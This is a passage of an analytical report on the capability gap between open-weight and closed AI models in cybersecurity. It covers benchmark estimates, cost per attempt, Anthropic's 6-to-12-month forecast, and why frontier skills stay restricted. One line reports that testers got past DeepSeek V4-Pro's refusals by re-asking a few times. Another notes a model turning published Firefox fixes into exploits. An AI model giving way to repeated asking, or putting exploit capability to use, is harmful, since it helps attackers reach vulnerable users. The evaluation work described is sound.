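| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, public tests | 4 to 6 |
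| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, private tests | 8 to 10 |

The newest estimate, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It does not show that the gap has grown since July, because the two organisations use different tests and their ranges overlap. In May, Epoch AI described the gap in general capability as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

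*How far behind are open models?* points to a possible problem with all such figures. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models looked much closer to closed ones when the questions were public than when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The result on private questions is probably the better guide to how a model does on unfamiliar work, though it comes from only eight benchmarks.

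Price matters as well as the gap. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Refusals by the open-weight models barely interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

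### Testing the 6-to-12-month forecast

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The six-month mark passed only recently, on December 2, and the prediction can't be proved wrong before June 2027.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched the Preview's first result on AISI's range when Anthropic made the forecast, and OpenAI's Astra models have since beaten a much harder range. It is less clear that "many" companies have reached this level. Anthropic's comparison table for the 5.2 models gives no cybersecurity score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though that model is competitive at several other kinds of work. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models on cybersecurity.

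The measured gaps give a rough date for an open-weight equal to Mythos Preview, if one adds them to the Preview's launch on April 7:

- A gap of 4 to 7 months gives a date between August 7 and November 7, 2026.
- A gap of 6 to 7 months gives one between October 7 and November 7.
- A gap of 8 to 10 months gives one between December 7 and February 7, 2027.

By the first two estimates, such a model should already exist. GLM-5.3 is the obvious candidate, but it probably falls slightly short. Epoch AI published its result for GLM-5.3 on October 16, and 6 to 7 months before that is mid-March to mid-April. GLM-5.3 must have come out before the result was published, so the closed models it matched were most likely older than the Preview.

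The gap also may not stay constant. AISI warned that its July estimate covered progress only up to February, and did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If those jumps depended on something hard to copy, the gap could grow for a while.

So far, the forecast looks right about OpenAI, but it is too early to judge it for everyone else. Anthropic had an interest in making the forecast, since an approaching danger justified giving selected defenders a head start. But OpenAI had expected much the same in February, when it was arguing for wider access. The worst outcome in the forecast is the release of a Mythos-class model without safeguards, and no such release has been confirmed yet. It would most likely happen through an open-weight release.

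### Why the newest capability stays restricted

A particular skill can become common within a year while the most advanced skills always remain restricted, because the frontier keeps moving. If open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones, then by November anyone can download a model that does anything a closed model could do in April. By then, closed models will have improved for another seven months, and developers will be restricting the skills those models have gained.

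The same gap in months can also mean a larger gap in ability. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete doubles every D months. The best closed model can then handle tasks longer than the best open-weight model by a factor of:

R = 2^(G/D)

AISI cites measurements that put the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI models can complete at 4.2 months. At that rate, if open-weight models trail closed models by four months, closed models could complete tasks about twice as long. With a seven-month lag, the tasks could be about three times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed at seven, they could be about five times as long, so the difference in ability could grow even if the lag did not.

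Developers have good reason to loosen restrictions on older skills. Once an attacker can download a model with a given skill, blocking that skill on a hosted model mostly inconveniences defenders. Defenders have also had time to fix the flaws that the older models could find. Neither reason applies to a skill that only one or two companies' models have, so the developer again starts by giving access to a small group.

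The hospital software firm's access therefore keeps improving but never catches up with the newest capabilities. By the time the firm could apply for Mythos in October, OpenAI had released a model and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced skills.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly people use it. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and fixing them. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and some hospital equipment goes years without one.

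Fixes to open-source software can help attackers, because developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and the correction shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Exploiting a published fix is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, as Mythos can, but it works against anyone who hasn't yet received the update. If restricted models find flaws faster than vendors can deliver fixes, people using cheaper open-weight models may have more fixes to turn into exploits before the updates arrive.
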